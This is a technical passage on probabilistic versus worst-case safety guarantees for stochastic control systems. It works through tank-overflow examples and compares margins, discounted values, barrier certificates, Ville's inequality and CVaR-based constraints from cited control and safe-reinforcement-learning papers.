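*Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs* (Omidi, Petrik and colleagues, 2025) handles random dynamics without a discount factor. It gives a reward of 1 for each step in a safe state and 0 for each step in failure, and treats every failure as permanent. A trajectory that never fails has an average reward of 1. One that fails at step k has an average of k/n over its first n steps, which approaches 0 as n grows. The expected long-run average is therefore the probability of never failing. This probability is 0 for Systems 6 and 7 and 0.2 for System 1.

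Omidi and colleagues prove that when a controller can choose its actions, the best achievable long-run average equals the highest achievable probability of staying safe forever. They compute this value with a linear program, which optimises a weighted sum under linear constraints. The program has two unknowns for each state, called the gain and the bias. The gain is the long-run average, and the bias captures what happens before the system settles into its long-run behaviour.

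The bias also removes the ambiguity in the plain safety recursion. For a tank that stays safe forever, the constraint on the gain alone has the gain on both sides, so any number satisfies it. The other constraint requires gain plus bias to be at least 1 plus bias, so the gain must be at least 1. In System 7 the gain is 0 and the bias is 1/h = 200, the average number of safe steps before failure. The bias partly answers the objection about eventual failure, because a tank with a hazard of one in a billion also has a gain of 0 but has a bias of a billion.

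Omidi and colleagues tested the average-reward method on an inverted pendulum and on a simple system with position and speed. They compared it with the discounted method of Akametalu and colleagues, whose safe set changed with the discount rate. The average-reward method gave the same result as the other method did without discounting, and its computing time grew more slowly with the number of states. For the pendulum, lowering the required safety probability from 100 percent towards 40 percent nearly doubled the accepted set.

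The method needs a finite set of states and known transition probabilities. In these tests, Omidi and colleagues estimated the probabilities from 100 simulations for each state-action pair. Estimating System 7's hazard this way would have had a 61 percent chance of showing no failures. The calculated probability of staying safe forever would then have been 1, although the true probability is 0.

### One discount factor for all starting states

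No γ works for every system, but a single γ may work for every starting state of a given system. If the system has finitely many states, we can find a γ that works for each state separately and take the largest. If it has infinitely many, the required values might come arbitrarily close to 1.

In *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, Xue and Ong (2026) solve this problem for the probability of reaching a target safely. Let τ be the number of steps the system takes to reach the target without leaving the safe region. They define the value as E[γ^τ], where γ^τ counts as 0 if the system never succeeds. This is the probability of succeeding before the episode ends, so it never exceeds the true probability of success, and it approaches that probability as γ approaches 1. This guarantee holds under random dynamics, unlike that of Hsu and colleagues.

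Suppose the true probability is above a required level ε at every starting state. Xue and Ong prove that some single γ below 1 keeps the discounted value above ε at all of them if three further conditions hold:

- The next state depends continuously on the present one for each disturbance.
- The safe region and the target do not include their boundaries.
- The set of starting states is closed and bounded.

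If a run succeeds within k steps, runs from sufficiently close starting states also succeed within k steps under the same disturbances. A γ that works for one starting state therefore works for nearby starting states. Because the set is closed and bounded, finitely many such neighbourhoods cover it, and the largest of their γ values works for the whole set. The probability must be strictly above ε; otherwise the required γ may approach 1 along a sequence of starting states.

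The same result applies to safety if we treat failure as the target, so that E[γ^τ] = 1 − S. If every starting state in such a set has a failure probability above δ, some single γ makes 1 − S greater than δ for all of them, and a test that requires S ≥ 1 − δ rejects them all. This is consistent with the argument about limits, where we fixed γ and then changed the system. But the theorem gives no bound on how close to 1 the common γ has to be.

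In Xue and Ong's example, γ had to be very close to 1. In simulations, the lowest success probability over the starting states was about 84 percent. Xue and Ong searched for barrier certificates, here polynomials of degree 8 to 20 that prove a lower bound on this probability. With γ = 0.9, they could not certify even 70 percent at any of these degrees. With γ = 0.999, they certified 70 percent at degree 10 and 83 percent at degree 20. With γ = 0.9999, they certified 80 percent at degree 14. With an alternative formulation that replaces the discount factor with a second function, they certified 80 percent at degree 12.

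## How the worst-case margin departs from failure probability, and what each reading makes a controller choose

The worst-case margin R uses no averaging or discounting, so it avoids the errors found in Systems 1 to 7. All seven can fail, and R is negative in each. If R is zero or more, no trajectory that the disturbances can produce contains a failure. Every expected value is then also zero or more, because R is the lowest quantity in the chain of inequalities.

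The converses do not hold. R can be negative when every expected value is positive and failure is extremely unlikely. In a continuous system, it can be negative even when the failure probability is zero.

### A one-in-a-million overflow

Suppose a stormwater tank has 1 cubic metre of room. With probability 0.999999 it keeps that room for good, and with probability 0.000001 it overflows by 1 cubic metre. R is −1, while

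U = 0.999999 × 1 + 0.000001 × (−1) = 0.999998.

As in the wet-floor example, the probability of the failure does not affect R unless that probability is zero, in which case R jumps to 1. R therefore cannot rank systems by how likely they are to fail. System 2 fails in 0.1 percent of storms and has an R of −2000, while System 1 fails in 80 percent and has an R of −1.

Test data are also a poor guide to R. About 99.9 percent of 1,000-rollout test sets would not include the one-in-a-million overflow, and the lowest margin in those sets would be 1. The lowest margin in a sample is never below R but may be far above it, so an engineer has to derive R from a model of the disturbances.

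### Gaussian noise

Now suppose a controller aims for a margin of 1 at every step, but misses by a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Failure at any one step requires an error of ten standard deviations in the wrong direction, which has a probability of about 10⁻²³. But a Gaussian distribution has no lowest value, so R is minus infinity. For a single step that starts at a margin of 1, U is about 0.96.

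R is minus infinity for every other policy too. A controller that aimed for a margin of 0 would fail with probability 1/2 at each step and have the same R. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) notes that the standard tools for safe control, including reachability, generally do not apply to unbounded disturbances.

This pessimism has some basis over an unlimited period. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) states that under unbounded noise a system will leave its safe set in finite time with probability 1. This is true of the controller that always aims for 1, although at 50 steps a second it would take about 80 trillion years on average to fail. But if the controller could aim for 1, then 2, then 3 and so on, as a robot might by retreating across an open field, its total failure probability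 over all time would be about 10⁻²³, so the statement is not true of every system.

When the safe region is small compared with the noise, failure comes quickly. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, describe a system that must stay between −1 and 1 under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Even with the best control, which is to aim for 0, the system has a more than 30 percent chance of failing at every step. R is minus infinity both for this system and for one that would take trillions of years to fail, so it does not distinguish them.

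Mestres and colleagues therefore consider only a finite number of steps, H. If each step from a safe state has a failure probability of at most p, the system stays safe for all H steps with probability at least (1 − p)ᴴ. A p of about 0.005 percent is enough to keep the failure probability below 5 percent over 1,000 steps.

### A bad value with probability zero

Let a disturbance d take any value between 0 and 1, all equally likely. The tank keeps its 1 cubic metre of room unless d is exactly 0.5, in which case it overflows by 1 cubic metre. A single point has probability zero, so the failure probability is 0 and U is 1. But d can still equal 0.5, so R is −1. The tank is safe almost surely (with probability 1), but not against every disturbance.

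The two notions agree in finite systems, where every possible transition has positive probability. They also agree in the continuous systems that Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) study in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*. In these systems, the next state depends continuously on the present state and the disturbance, and disturbances close to any allowed value have positive probability. If one disturbance takes the system out of a closed set of safe states, sufficiently similar disturbances do so too, and together they have positive probability. So if the system almost surely never leaves a closed set, no disturbance can make it leave. This argument does not apply to the tank, because the tank's outcome jumps at d = 0.5.

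The two notions can also differ because of how we classify a margin of exactly zero. Suppose the margin is the distance between d and 0.5, which varies continuously with d and is zero only at d = 0.5. We count a margin of zero as safe, so no disturbance causes a failure. If we counted zero as a failure, the system would again fail with probability zero, but it would not be safe against the disturbance d = 0.5.

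In *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026) correct earlier theorems about what a worst-case value of exactly zero means. They count zero as a failure when the task is to avoid an obstacle, so a guarantee of safety needs a strictly positive value. In one of their examples, the disturbance can push only at full strength, left or right. By switching direction, it can force the system arbitrarily close to an obstacle, but it cannot force a collision. The worst-case value is therefore 0, even though the controller can always avoid the obstacle.

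### How the disturbance set decides the answer

To get a finite R, engineers usually put bounds on the noise. If we cut off the Gaussian error at ±0.5, the controller that aims for 1 has an R of 0.5, and with a cut-off of ±1.2 its R is −0.2. R changes sign at a cut-off of ±1, although the real system's failure probability is about 10⁻²³ per step whatever cut-off we choose. In one experiment in *Zonotents* (2026), a paper on predicting the states of noisy systems, Gaussian noise with and without a cut-off gave the same probabilities of unsafe events to within 10⁻¹².

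An R of 0.5 is a true worst case for the truncated noise. For the original noise it is a probabilistic statement, because the error exceeds ±0.5 about six times in ten million steps. In general, let D be the set of disturbances that the analysis allows, and let R_D be the lowest margin over all of them. If R_D is zero or more, a failure requires a disturbance outside D, so

failure probability ≤ P(disturbance outside D).

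An engineer can therefore satisfy a chance constraint by choosing a D that contains the disturbances of the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ and then requiring R_D ≥ 0. This requirement is stricter than the chance constraint, because many disturbances outside D are harmless. In the Gaussian example, half of them raise the margin.

*Adversarially Robust Geometric Safety Certificates for Nonholonomic Robots Against Maneuvering Obstacles* (2026) uses this method for a robot avoiding a moving obstacle. The method estimates the obstacle's abilities from noisy measurements and widens the estimates until they cover the true abilities with probability at least 1 − δ. The robot then guards against every manoeuvre that the widened estimates allow, and the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

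The required uncertainty set grows slowly as ε, the permitted probability of a violation, falls. For independent, bounded forecast errors of unknown distribution, *Robust Optimization for Green Ammonia Production* (2026) sets the set's size to √(2 ln(1/ε)). This is about 3.0 when ε is 1 percent and about 5.3 when ε is one in a million.

Even when disturbances are bounded, the worst case can be very unlikely because it may need many bad steps in a row. Omidi and colleagues, in their example with position and speed, drew noise from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and clamped it to between −1 and 1. Without the clamp, no state would have been safe with probability 1, because one large disturbance could break the speed limit. With the clamp, a disturbance of exactly 1 occurs in about 16 percent of steps, because every larger value becomes 1, but ten in a row have a probability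 of about one in 100 million.

Designers can also justify a disturbance set by stating where and how a system may operate. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the operational design domain, the conditions and assumptions about behaviour under which a system can be expected to operate safely. A nonnegative R then guarantees safety within that domain, but it does not measure the chance of leaving it.

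Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, studied rules for keeping a self-driving car at a provably safe following distance. They found that allowing for the worst combination of vehicle, road and weather can greatly restrict what the car may do, and that in some situations no guarantee is possible. They propose dividing the car's operating domain into much smaller ones, each with its own worst case. Probability then matters only for whether the car has switched to the right domain.

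### Three actions and three different choices

So far the policy has been fixed, and we have used the readings only to score it. In System 8, a tank has 10 cubic metres of room, and a controller must choose one of three gate settings before a storm. The margin does not change after the storm.

- Action A leads to a margin of 10 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3.
- Action B leads to a margin of 2 with probability 0.99 and −5 with probability 0.01.
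- Action C leads to a margin of −0.1 for certain.

| | U | Safety probability | R | Discounted value, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.7 | 0.7 | −1 | 7.03 |
| B | 1.93 | 0.99 | −5 | 2.737 |
| C | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.91 |

A controller that maximises U picks A, which has a 30 percent chance of failure. One that maximises the safety probability picks B. One that maximises R picks C, the only action that is certain to fail.

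C has the highest R because its overflow is shallow, and it would still have the highest R if B overflowed only once in a billion storms. Concern about severity does not justify choosing C either, because B's expected overflow is 0.05 cubic metres, lower than C's 0.1 and A's 0.3.

A filter that requires R ≥ 0 would reject all three actions. The controller then picks C only if it falls back on the action with the highest R. A filter that requires a positive discounted value would admit all three. The starting margin of 10 adds 0.1 × 10 = 1 to each value, which raises C from −0.09 to 0.91 even though C is certain to fail.

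Another action, D, leaves a margin of 0.5 for certain. Its U and R are both 0.5, its safety probability is 1 and its discounted value is 1.45. A controller that maximises the safety probability now picks D, and so does one that maximises R. A controller that maximises U still picks A, because A's U is 6.7 and D's is only 0.5.

This agreement between probability and the worst case holds in any finite system where at least one action cannot fail. The highest safety probability is then 1 and the highest R is zero or more, so both controllers pick an action that cannot fail. They may pick different ones. For example, another action that guaranteed a margin of 3 would tie with D on safety probability but have a higher R.

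### The dispute over conservatism

D may have a drawback that the margins do not measure, such as doing the task more slowly. Critics of worst-case design object to accepting such a drawback to remove a tiny risk. The economist Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, attacked maximin, the general rule behind worst-case design, which is to pick the option with the best worst outcome. In his example, a New Yorker can take a dull, badly paid local job or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Under maximin, the New Yorker must take the local job, however unlikely a plane crash is.

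Harsanyi objects that maximin lets behaviour depend entirely on one event, however unlikely. The tank's R has this defect, since it stays at −1 until the failure probability reaches exactly zero. He accepts that maximin sometimes gives reasonable decisions, but only where maximising expected utility would do about as well. This does not support maximising U, because U measures spare room in cubic metres, not utility. A designer who considered a 30 percent chance of overflow unacceptable would assign utilities that ruled out A.

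Control engineers make a more practical objection. Cosner and colleagues write that worst-case methods protect against adversarial disturbances, which are uncommon in practice. Their own method shows how far apart the worst case and the failure probability can be when the noise is bounded. Suppose the margin starts at m, does not fall on average, and never drops more than 1 below its expected value in a single step. If its variances over the whole period add up to at most v, the failure probability is at most

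(v/(m + v))^(m + v) × eᵐ.

With a starting margin of 10 and a variance of 0.01 per step, v is 1 after 100 steps. The bound is then (1/11)¹¹ × e¹⁰, or about 8 in 100 million. If the margin can drop by 1 at every step, R is 10 − 100 = −90.

Wu and colleagues measured how much worst-case design shrinks the region that can be certified safe in a system that has to stay inside a disc of radius 1. At distance r from the centre, a typical disturbance roughly halves the distance, but the largest, about 14 standard deviations from the average, multiplies it by 0.9 + r². That multiplier is at most 1 only when r² is at most 0.1, so a worst-case guarantee covers only a tenth of the disc's area. When they required only an 80 percent probability of staying safe forever, they could certify about 43 percent of the disc. Across nine test systems, the 80 percent requirement always gave a larger region than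 the worst-case methods, though in some the gain was modest.

*Data-Driven Stochastic Control* (2025) reports a physical example in which a worst-case analysis of bounded disturbances failed to yield any safety controller.

Supporters of worst-case design answer that some failures are unacceptable at any frequency. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, point out that limits on expected cost can permit rare catastrophes on individual trajectories. They require the probability of failure to be exactly zero, so a filter allows an action only if failure remains avoidable from every possible next state. In their view, this provides a clear operating envelope that engineers can audit and the public can trust.

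Oh and colleagues also dispute that such a filter must reduce performance. They prove that a policy trained under a perfect filter can do as well in the long run as the best policy that never fails. In two simulated driving tasks, a filter that checked each action by simulating a safe stop allowed no violations in any of five training runs, and the trained car performed at least as well as unfiltered ones. However, the theorem compares the filtered policy only with risk-free policies. In System 8 with action D, the filter allows only D, which matches the best safe policy even if B would do the task far better. The theorem also assumes that some states are safe under every possible disturbance, which is false for the controllers with Gaussian noise.

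Another argument for the worst case is that R requires only a disturbance set, whereas a safety probability requires a distribution, which may be wrong. If the true chance of overflow under B were 40 percent instead of the stated 1 percent, a controller that relied on the stated probabilities to choose among A, B and C would still pick B, although A would be more likely to stay safe. Peres (2021) defends maximin for decisions in which the probabilities are unknown, because it is simple to compute and because social norms require prudence from people who decide on behalf of others. But the engineer must still choose a disturbance set, and an engineer who does not know how likely large disturbances are will also find it hard to decide where to cut them off.

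Wu and colleagues give a reason why probabilistic design must still consider the worst case if a system has to run indefinitely. For the continuous systems they study, with a closed and bounded safe set, they prove that the system eventually fails with probability one from every starting state unless the safe set contains a region that no disturbance can make the system leave.

Their method combines the two approaches. It first finds a region that is safe against every disturbance, then uses sampled disturbances to bound the probability of reaching that region without failing on the way. The risk accumulates only until the system arrives. From one starting state in the disc, the system can reach the region in two steps, each with a success probability of at least 97 percent, so it stays safe forever with probability at least 0.97², or about 94 percent. An earlier method without the safe region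 multiplies by 0.97 at every step, so its guarantee drops to about 5 percent after 100 steps.

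## Which inequalities hold, and what they guarantee

Systems 1 to 8 show that the sign of an expected margin can be a very poor guide to the risk of failure. The size of the expected margin is more informative, provided we know the range of the margins. Suppose every margin in the system lies between −m and M, so no failure is deeper than m and no state has more than M to spare. Let s₀ be the starting state and p the probability that the system ever fails.

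### What the expected minimum margin guarantees

The minimum margin Z never exceeds the starting margin l(s₀), because the start is part of every trajectory. On failing trajectories Z is below 0. The average of Z is therefore at most (1 − p) l(s₀), and a positive U gives

safety probability ≥ U/l(s₀).

For System 1, the bound is 1.2/10, or 12 percent, while the true safety probability is 20 percent. The bound would be almost exact if the tank overflowed by only a tiny amount.

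A negative value sets a minimum on the failure probability. Z is at least −m on failing trajectories and at least 0 on the others, so U ≥ −pm and p ≥ −U/m. The discounted values are never below U, so a negative discounted value V also gives p ≥ −V/m. In System 4, where m = 1, U = −0.2 gives a minimum of 20 percent and V_out = −0.08 gives a minimum of only 8 percent. The true failure probability is 60 percent. The rule does not extend to the worst-case margin R, because R lies below U. Applied to System 2, where R = −2000, it would give a failure probability of 100 percent, when the true figure is 0.1 percent.

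Certifying that failure is rare works better if we know how shallow a failure can be. If every failure is at least d deep, then U ≤ (1 − p) l(s₀) − pd, which rearranges to

p ≤ (l(s₀) − U)/(l(s₀) + d).

With l(s₀) = d = 1, the right side is (1 − U)/2, so a positive U shows only that the failure probability is below 50 percent. Certifying a failure probability of at most 1 percent requires a U of at least 0.98, and certifying one in a million requires at least 0.999998. A learned critic that is off by 0.02 could therefore assign the same value to a tank that never fails and one that fails 1 percent of the time.

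The bound is exact for Systems 1, 2 and 4, where every safe trajectory has a minimum margin equal to the starting margin. It can be very loose elsewhere. Action B in System 8 starts with a margin of 10 cubic metres, and safe storms leave 2. Its U is 1.93 and its failures have a minimum margin of −5, so the bound is 8.07/15, or 54 percent, although B fails only 1 percent of the time. Most of the fall from 10 to 1.93 comes from safe storms, but we cannot tell this from U alone.

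A low failure probability guarantees a nonnegative U only if safe states also have some minimum margin. If every safe state has a margin of at least c, then U ≥ (1 − p)c − pm, which is nonnegative when p ≤ c/(c + m). The same argument with S in place of 1 − p gives a lower bound for G, and therefore for all four discounted values.

### What a discounted value guarantees

For any of the four discounted values V, the discounted safety probability satisfies

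S ≥ V/M.

It is enough to prove this for V_in, the largest of the four. In a failure state, V_in is negative and S is 0, so V_in is below M·S. In a safe state,

V_in(s) ≤ (1 − γ)M + γ E[V_in(s')], while M·S(s) = (1 − γ)M + γ E[M·S(s')].

Let D be the largest amount by which V_in exceeds M·S in any state. Subtracting the two lines shows that the excess in a safe state is at most γ times the average excess in the next state, and so at most γD. A positive D would have to be at most γD, which is impossible, so V_in is at most M·S everywhere.

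For System 1 at γ = 0.9, the bound is 2.08/10 = 0.208, and S is 0.28. If we also know that failures are at least d deep, the same argument gives S ≥ (V + d)/(M + d). For System 1, d = 1, so this bound is 3.08/11 = 0.28, which equals S.

M must be the highest margin the system can reach. In System 5, V_out and the starting margin are both 1, so dividing by the starting margin would imply that S is 1, when it is actually 0.514. Dividing by the correct M of 5 gives a valid lower bound of 0.2. The starting margin is a valid divisor only for G, because the lowest margin up to time T cannot exceed it.

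S refers to a random end time, whereas an operator usually wants to know the risk over a fixed number of steps. As with the discounted value of Xue and Ong, 1 − S = E[γ^τ], where τ is now the step at which the first failure occurs. If the system fails within N steps, γ^τ is at least γᴺ. Therefore 1 − S ≥ γᴺ × P(failure within N steps), or

P(failure within N steps) ≤ (1 − S)/γᴺ.

System 6 meets this bound exactly. Its gate opens at step 100, 1 − S is γ¹⁰⁰, and the bound for 100 steps is 1. For System 7 at γ = 0.99, 1 − S is 0.331. The bound over 20 steps is 40 percent, but the true failure probability is 9.5 percent, and from 110 steps onward the bound exceeds 100 percent. Guaranteeing at most a 1 percent chance of failure over 1,000 steps requires 1 − S to be at most about 0.4 percent at γ = 0.999, and at most about 4 in 10 million at γ = 0.99.

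### Ville's inequality and a guarantee for the whole lifetime

Without discounting, V_in gives a guarantee with no time limit. The proof uses a supermartingale, a random process whose average next value, given everything so far, is at most its current value. For example, a gambler's money is a supermartingale if every game is fair or favours the house.

Ville's inequality, from 1939, applies to supermartingales that never go below zero. If such a process starts at W₀, then for any λ above zero

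P(the process ever reaches λ) ≤ W₀/λ.

For example, a gambler who cannot go into debt has at most a one in ten chance of ever turning £100 into £1,000. To prove the inequality, suppose the gambler stops playing when their wealth reaches λ. Their average wealth at any step k is at most W₀. They have at least λ if they have stopped by step k, and at least 0 otherwise, so λ × P(reached λ by step k) ≤ W₀. This holds for every k, so it also holds for the chance of ever reaching λ.

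To apply this to safety, we need a process that rises as danger grows. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, which builds on earlier bounds by Kushner, subtracts a safety function from its upper limit. Let V be the undiscounted V_in and let W = M − V(s) in the present state s. W has the three properties we need:

- V is at most l(s), which is at most M, so W is never negative.
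- V(s) = min{l(s), E[V(s')]} is at most E[V(s')], so W never rises on average.
- In a failure state V is negative, so W is above M.

Ville's inequality with λ = M then says that the system ever fails with probability at most (M − V(s₀))/M, or

lifetime safety probability ≥ V(s₀)/M.

In System 4, V is 1 and M is 5, so the bound is 20 percent, while the true safety probability is 40 percent. If the tank's failure probability is 99 percent instead, V is still 1 but M is 199, so the bound drops to 0.5 percent and the true safety probability is 1 percent. A large margin that inflates V_in also increases M, so the ratio V/M remains a valid bound even though V_in is misleading.

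The proof needs only V(s) ≤ l(s) and V(s) ≤ E[V(s')], not the full equation for V, so a solution that is too low still gives a valid bound. A learned critic may break the second condition slightly. If V(s) exceeds the average next value by up to c, a theorem stated by Cosner and colleagues bounds the probability of failure within N steps by 1 − (V(s₀) − cN)/M. With M = 10 and c = 0.01, the error alone adds 100 percentage points to this bound over 1,000 steps.

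Ville's inequality also requires the margin to have an upper limit. Cosner and colleagues simulated a two-legged robot walking around an obstacle, using the distance to the obstacle as the safety function. That distance has no upper limit, so they used their variance-based bound instead.

### Why the lifetime guarantee fails under discounting

A discounted V_in satisfies V(s) ≤ (1 − γ)M + γ E[V(s')], which rearranges to

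E[M − V(s')] ≤ (M − V(s))/γ.

M − V can therefore grow by a factor of up to 1/γ at each step, so it is no longer a supermartingale. In System 7 at γ = 0.99, M − V is 0.662 while the tank works, and its average after the next step is 0.669, which is larger by a factor of exactly 1/0.99. In System 6, which has no randomness, M − V rises from 0.732 at the start to 2 when the gate opens.

Multiplying the process by γᵏ at step k cancels the growth. A failure within N steps then pushes the new process above γᴺM, and Ville's inequality gives

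P(failure within N steps) ≤ (1 − V(s₀)/M)/γᴺ.

Substituting S ≥ V/M into the earlier bound for N steps gives the same result. As N grows, the right side grows without limit unless V(s₀) equals M, so a discounted value gives no useful information about the whole lifetime. Xue and Ong's certificates remain valid under discounting because their discounted probability of success never exceeds the true one.

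### Stochastic barrier certificates

A stochastic barrier certificate is a function B that is never negative, is at least 1 in every failure state, and does not rise on average from any safe state. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the system ever fails is then at most B(s₀). Engineers can search for such a function directly. One example is 1 − V/M, where V is the undiscounted V_in.

Xue (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification*, proves that this method can in principle establish any true lower bound on the lifetime safety probability. From a given starting state, a certificate with B(s₀) ≤ 1 − ε exists exactly when that probability is at least ε. When it is, the failure probability itself is such a certificate, because it meets all the conditions. In System 4, the failure probability is 0.6 at the start, 1 after an overflow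 and 0 once the pump has drained the tank. The certificate 1 − V/M gives a looser bound of 0.8 at the start because of the choice of function.

Xue obtains the conditions by replacing an equality with an inequality in the exact equation for the failure probability. The constant 1 also solves that equation, but the bound is still valid because every function that meets the conditions is at least as large as the failure probability. A poorly chosen function gives a weak bound.

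Over a fixed number of steps, *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* derives barrier certificates from dynamic programming, which works backwards from the final step. The exact calculation starts with 1 in each failure state and 0 in each safe state. Each round keeps the 1s and replaces the value of every safe state with the average over its next states. After N rounds, the result is the probability of failure within N steps. If we start instead from a function B that is at least as large as these labels, every later result is at least as large too. If B rises by at most β on average in one step from any safe state, then

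P(failure within N steps) ≤ B(s₀) + βN.

This works very well for System 7. If we use the labels as B, then B(s₀) is 0 and β is the hazard, 0.005. Over 20 steps the bound is 10 percent, close to the true value of 9.5 percent and far below the 40 percent obtained from S.

The labels give a much weaker guarantee when some safe states are close to failure, because β is the largest average rise from any safe state and the bound adds it at every step. *A Unifying Perspective* gives the example of a point that starts within 0.25 of the centre, moves by a Gaussian amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, and must stay between −1 and 1 for ten steps. From the edge of the safe region, the point leaves on the next step about half the time, so β is about 0.5 and the labels guarantee nothing, whereas a degree-4 polynomial guarantees a safety probability of 82.75 percent.

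Dividing the region into small cells and working backwards over them gives 75.6 percent with cells of width 0.1 and 97.5 percent with cells of width 0.02. The result approaches the true probability as the cells shrink. Barrier certificates of the B(s₀) + βN kind usually take less computation, but their bounds are not guaranteed to approach the true probability.

Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, use the same backward argument to find where older conditions are stricter than necessary. In failure states, the proof requires only that the calculated bound is at least 1 at every step. Because the bound moves in one direction over time, checking the first and last steps is enough. They tested the relaxed conditions on a number that starts at −0.9 and is multiplied at each step by a random factor between −1.5 and 0.5. The number has a 23.2 percent probability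 of leaving the range from −1 to 1 within 50 steps. The relaxed conditions gave tighter bounds than the standard ones in this example, but not in a second example with a Gaussian random walk.

### Counting violations

Many safe reinforcement learning methods limit the expected total of violations and do not use margins. Wachi and colleagues describe this constraint as one of the most popular, because the total has the same form as an ordinary sum of rewards.

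Let K be the number of failure states the system visits in steps 0 to N. K is at least 1 if the system fails and 0 if it does not, so

P(failure within N steps) ≤ E[K].

This holds for every system and needs no information about M, m or d. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) expresses it as a share of steps. If the expected share of safe steps is at least 1 − δ/(N + 1), the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − δ.

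A low failure probability does not guarantee a low expected number of violations, E[K]. Over 20 steps, System 7 has a failure probability of 9.5 percent but an expected 1.02 violations. A blocked drain overfills the tank permanently, so a single failure counts again at every later step. Ending the episode at the first violation, or counting only that one, makes E[K] equal to the failure probability.

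The limit on E[K] must also be small. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that a limit on total violations can allow violations in every trajectory. For example, a policy that fails exactly five times in every episode meets a limit of five per episode.

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain also bounded how much reward is lost by imposing the stricter requirement. If a policy class is rich enough to represent every policy, the best reward under the limit E[K] ≤ δ is lower than the best reward under the chance constraint by at most λδN/(N + 1), where λ measures how quickly the best reward rises as the limit on the expected share of unsafe steps loosens. The loss is small when δ is small and safety is easy to achieve, but λ also depends on δ and can be large for a demanding task.

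A practical reason to accept this drawback is that a direct estimate of how a policy change affects the failure probability is very noisy, because it depends on the whole episode. Chen and Paternain propose a compromise that counts the runs of L consecutive steps containing a violation. With L = 1 this counts single violations, and with L equal to the length of the episode the expected count is the failure probability. The expected count is never below the failure probability, because any failed episode contains at least one such run. In simulated tasks, the compromise balanced reward and safety better than either extreme.

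However, longer runs do not always give a tighter bound. A single violation in the middle of an episode lies in one run of length 1 but in two runs of length 2.

Discounting weakens this method as well. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a limit on total cost guarantees the chance constraint exactly at γ = 1. At lower γ there is an error, which disappears as γ approaches 1. The error is largest when all failures come at the last step, where their discounted cost is smallest. With γ = 0.99 and N = 100, a limit meant to keep the failure probability at or below 1 percent guarantees only that it is at most 1.7 percent, and with N = 1,000 it guarantees nothing. The paper restores the exact guarantee by tightening the limit, which makes the constraint more conservative.

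### The average of the worst cases

Between the worst case and the overall average lies the conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, the average over the worst cases that Chapman and colleagues use. With the signs reversed and δ as the share of cases, their formula is

CVaR = the maximum over c of c − E[max{c − Z, 0}]/δ.

For action B in System 8 and δ = 5 percent, the worst 5 percent of storms consists of the 1 percent that end at −5 and another 4 percent that end at 2. Their average is (−0.05 + 0.08)/0.05 = 0.6. The formula gives the same result at c = 2.

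CVaR is never below R, because an average cannot be lower than the lowest outcome. It is never above U, because U also includes the better outcomes, which cannot lower the average. For System 2 at δ = 5 percent, R is −2000, CVaR is −39.02 and U is −1.001.

If CVaR is zero or more, the failure probability is at most δ. If the failure probability were higher than δ, the worst share δ of outcomes would all be failures, and their average margin, which is CVaR, would be negative. Action B passes this test at 5 percent, so we can certify a failure probability of at most 5 percent without knowing M, m or d. The bound from U certified only 54 percent.

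The average over the worst outcomes also gives a useful result where R does not. For the controller that aims for a margin of 1 with a Gaussian error of 0.1, R is minus infinity after one step, but the average over the worst 1 percent of outcomes is about 0.73. Chapman and colleagues argue that designing drains for the single worst flow may be too expensive, and that averages over different shares of the worst cases give designers a range of capacities to choose from.

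CVaR is stricter than a chance constraint. System 2 fails 0.1 percent of the time, so it easily satisfies a chance constraint with δ = 5 percent, but its CVaR is strongly negative because its rare failure is so deep. The sign of CVaR also depends on the margin's scale. Multiplying System 2's spare room by 41 would make its CVaR positive. On every scale, a positive CVaR still guarantees that the probability of failure is below δ.

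CVaR is harder to compute than U. Chapman and colleagues add the largest cost so far to the state and then solve a separate dynamic program for each value of c. Known bounds can sometimes replace that calculation:

- The best 1 − δ of outcomes average at most l(s₀), so CVaR is nonnegative whenever U ≥ (1 − δ) l(s₀).
- If safe states have margins of at least c and failures are at most m deep, CVaR is nonnegative whenever p ≤ δc/(c + m).

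### How the readings relate

In the table, δ is 5 percent, γ is fixed below 1, and V stands for any of the four discounted values. Each cell shows whether the requirement on the left guarantees the one at the top. "Implies with known bounds" means that the requirement on the left is not enough as it stands, but a stricter version is enough if we know suitable limits on the margins. The number in brackets identifies a system that meets the requirement on the left but not the one at the top. For System 8, the counterexample is action B. In the row for S, System 6 has a gate that opens at step 300, which gives an S of 95.1 percent although failure is certain.

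| | R ≥ 0 | CVaR ≥ 0 | p ≤ 5% | S ≥ 95% | U ≥ 0 | V ≥ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R ≥ 0** | – | Implies | Implies | Implies | Implies | Implies |
| **CVaR ≥ 0** | Fails (8) | – | Implies | Implies | Implies | Implies |
| **p ≤ 5%** | Fails (2) | Implies with known bounds (2) | – | Implies | Implies with known bounds (2) | Implies with known bounds (2) |
| **S ≥ 95%** | Fails (2) | Fails (6) | Fails (6) | – | Fails (6) | Implies with known bounds (2) |
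| **U ≥ 0** | Fails (1) | Implies with known bounds (1) | Implies with known bounds (1) | Implies with known bounds (1) | – | Implies |
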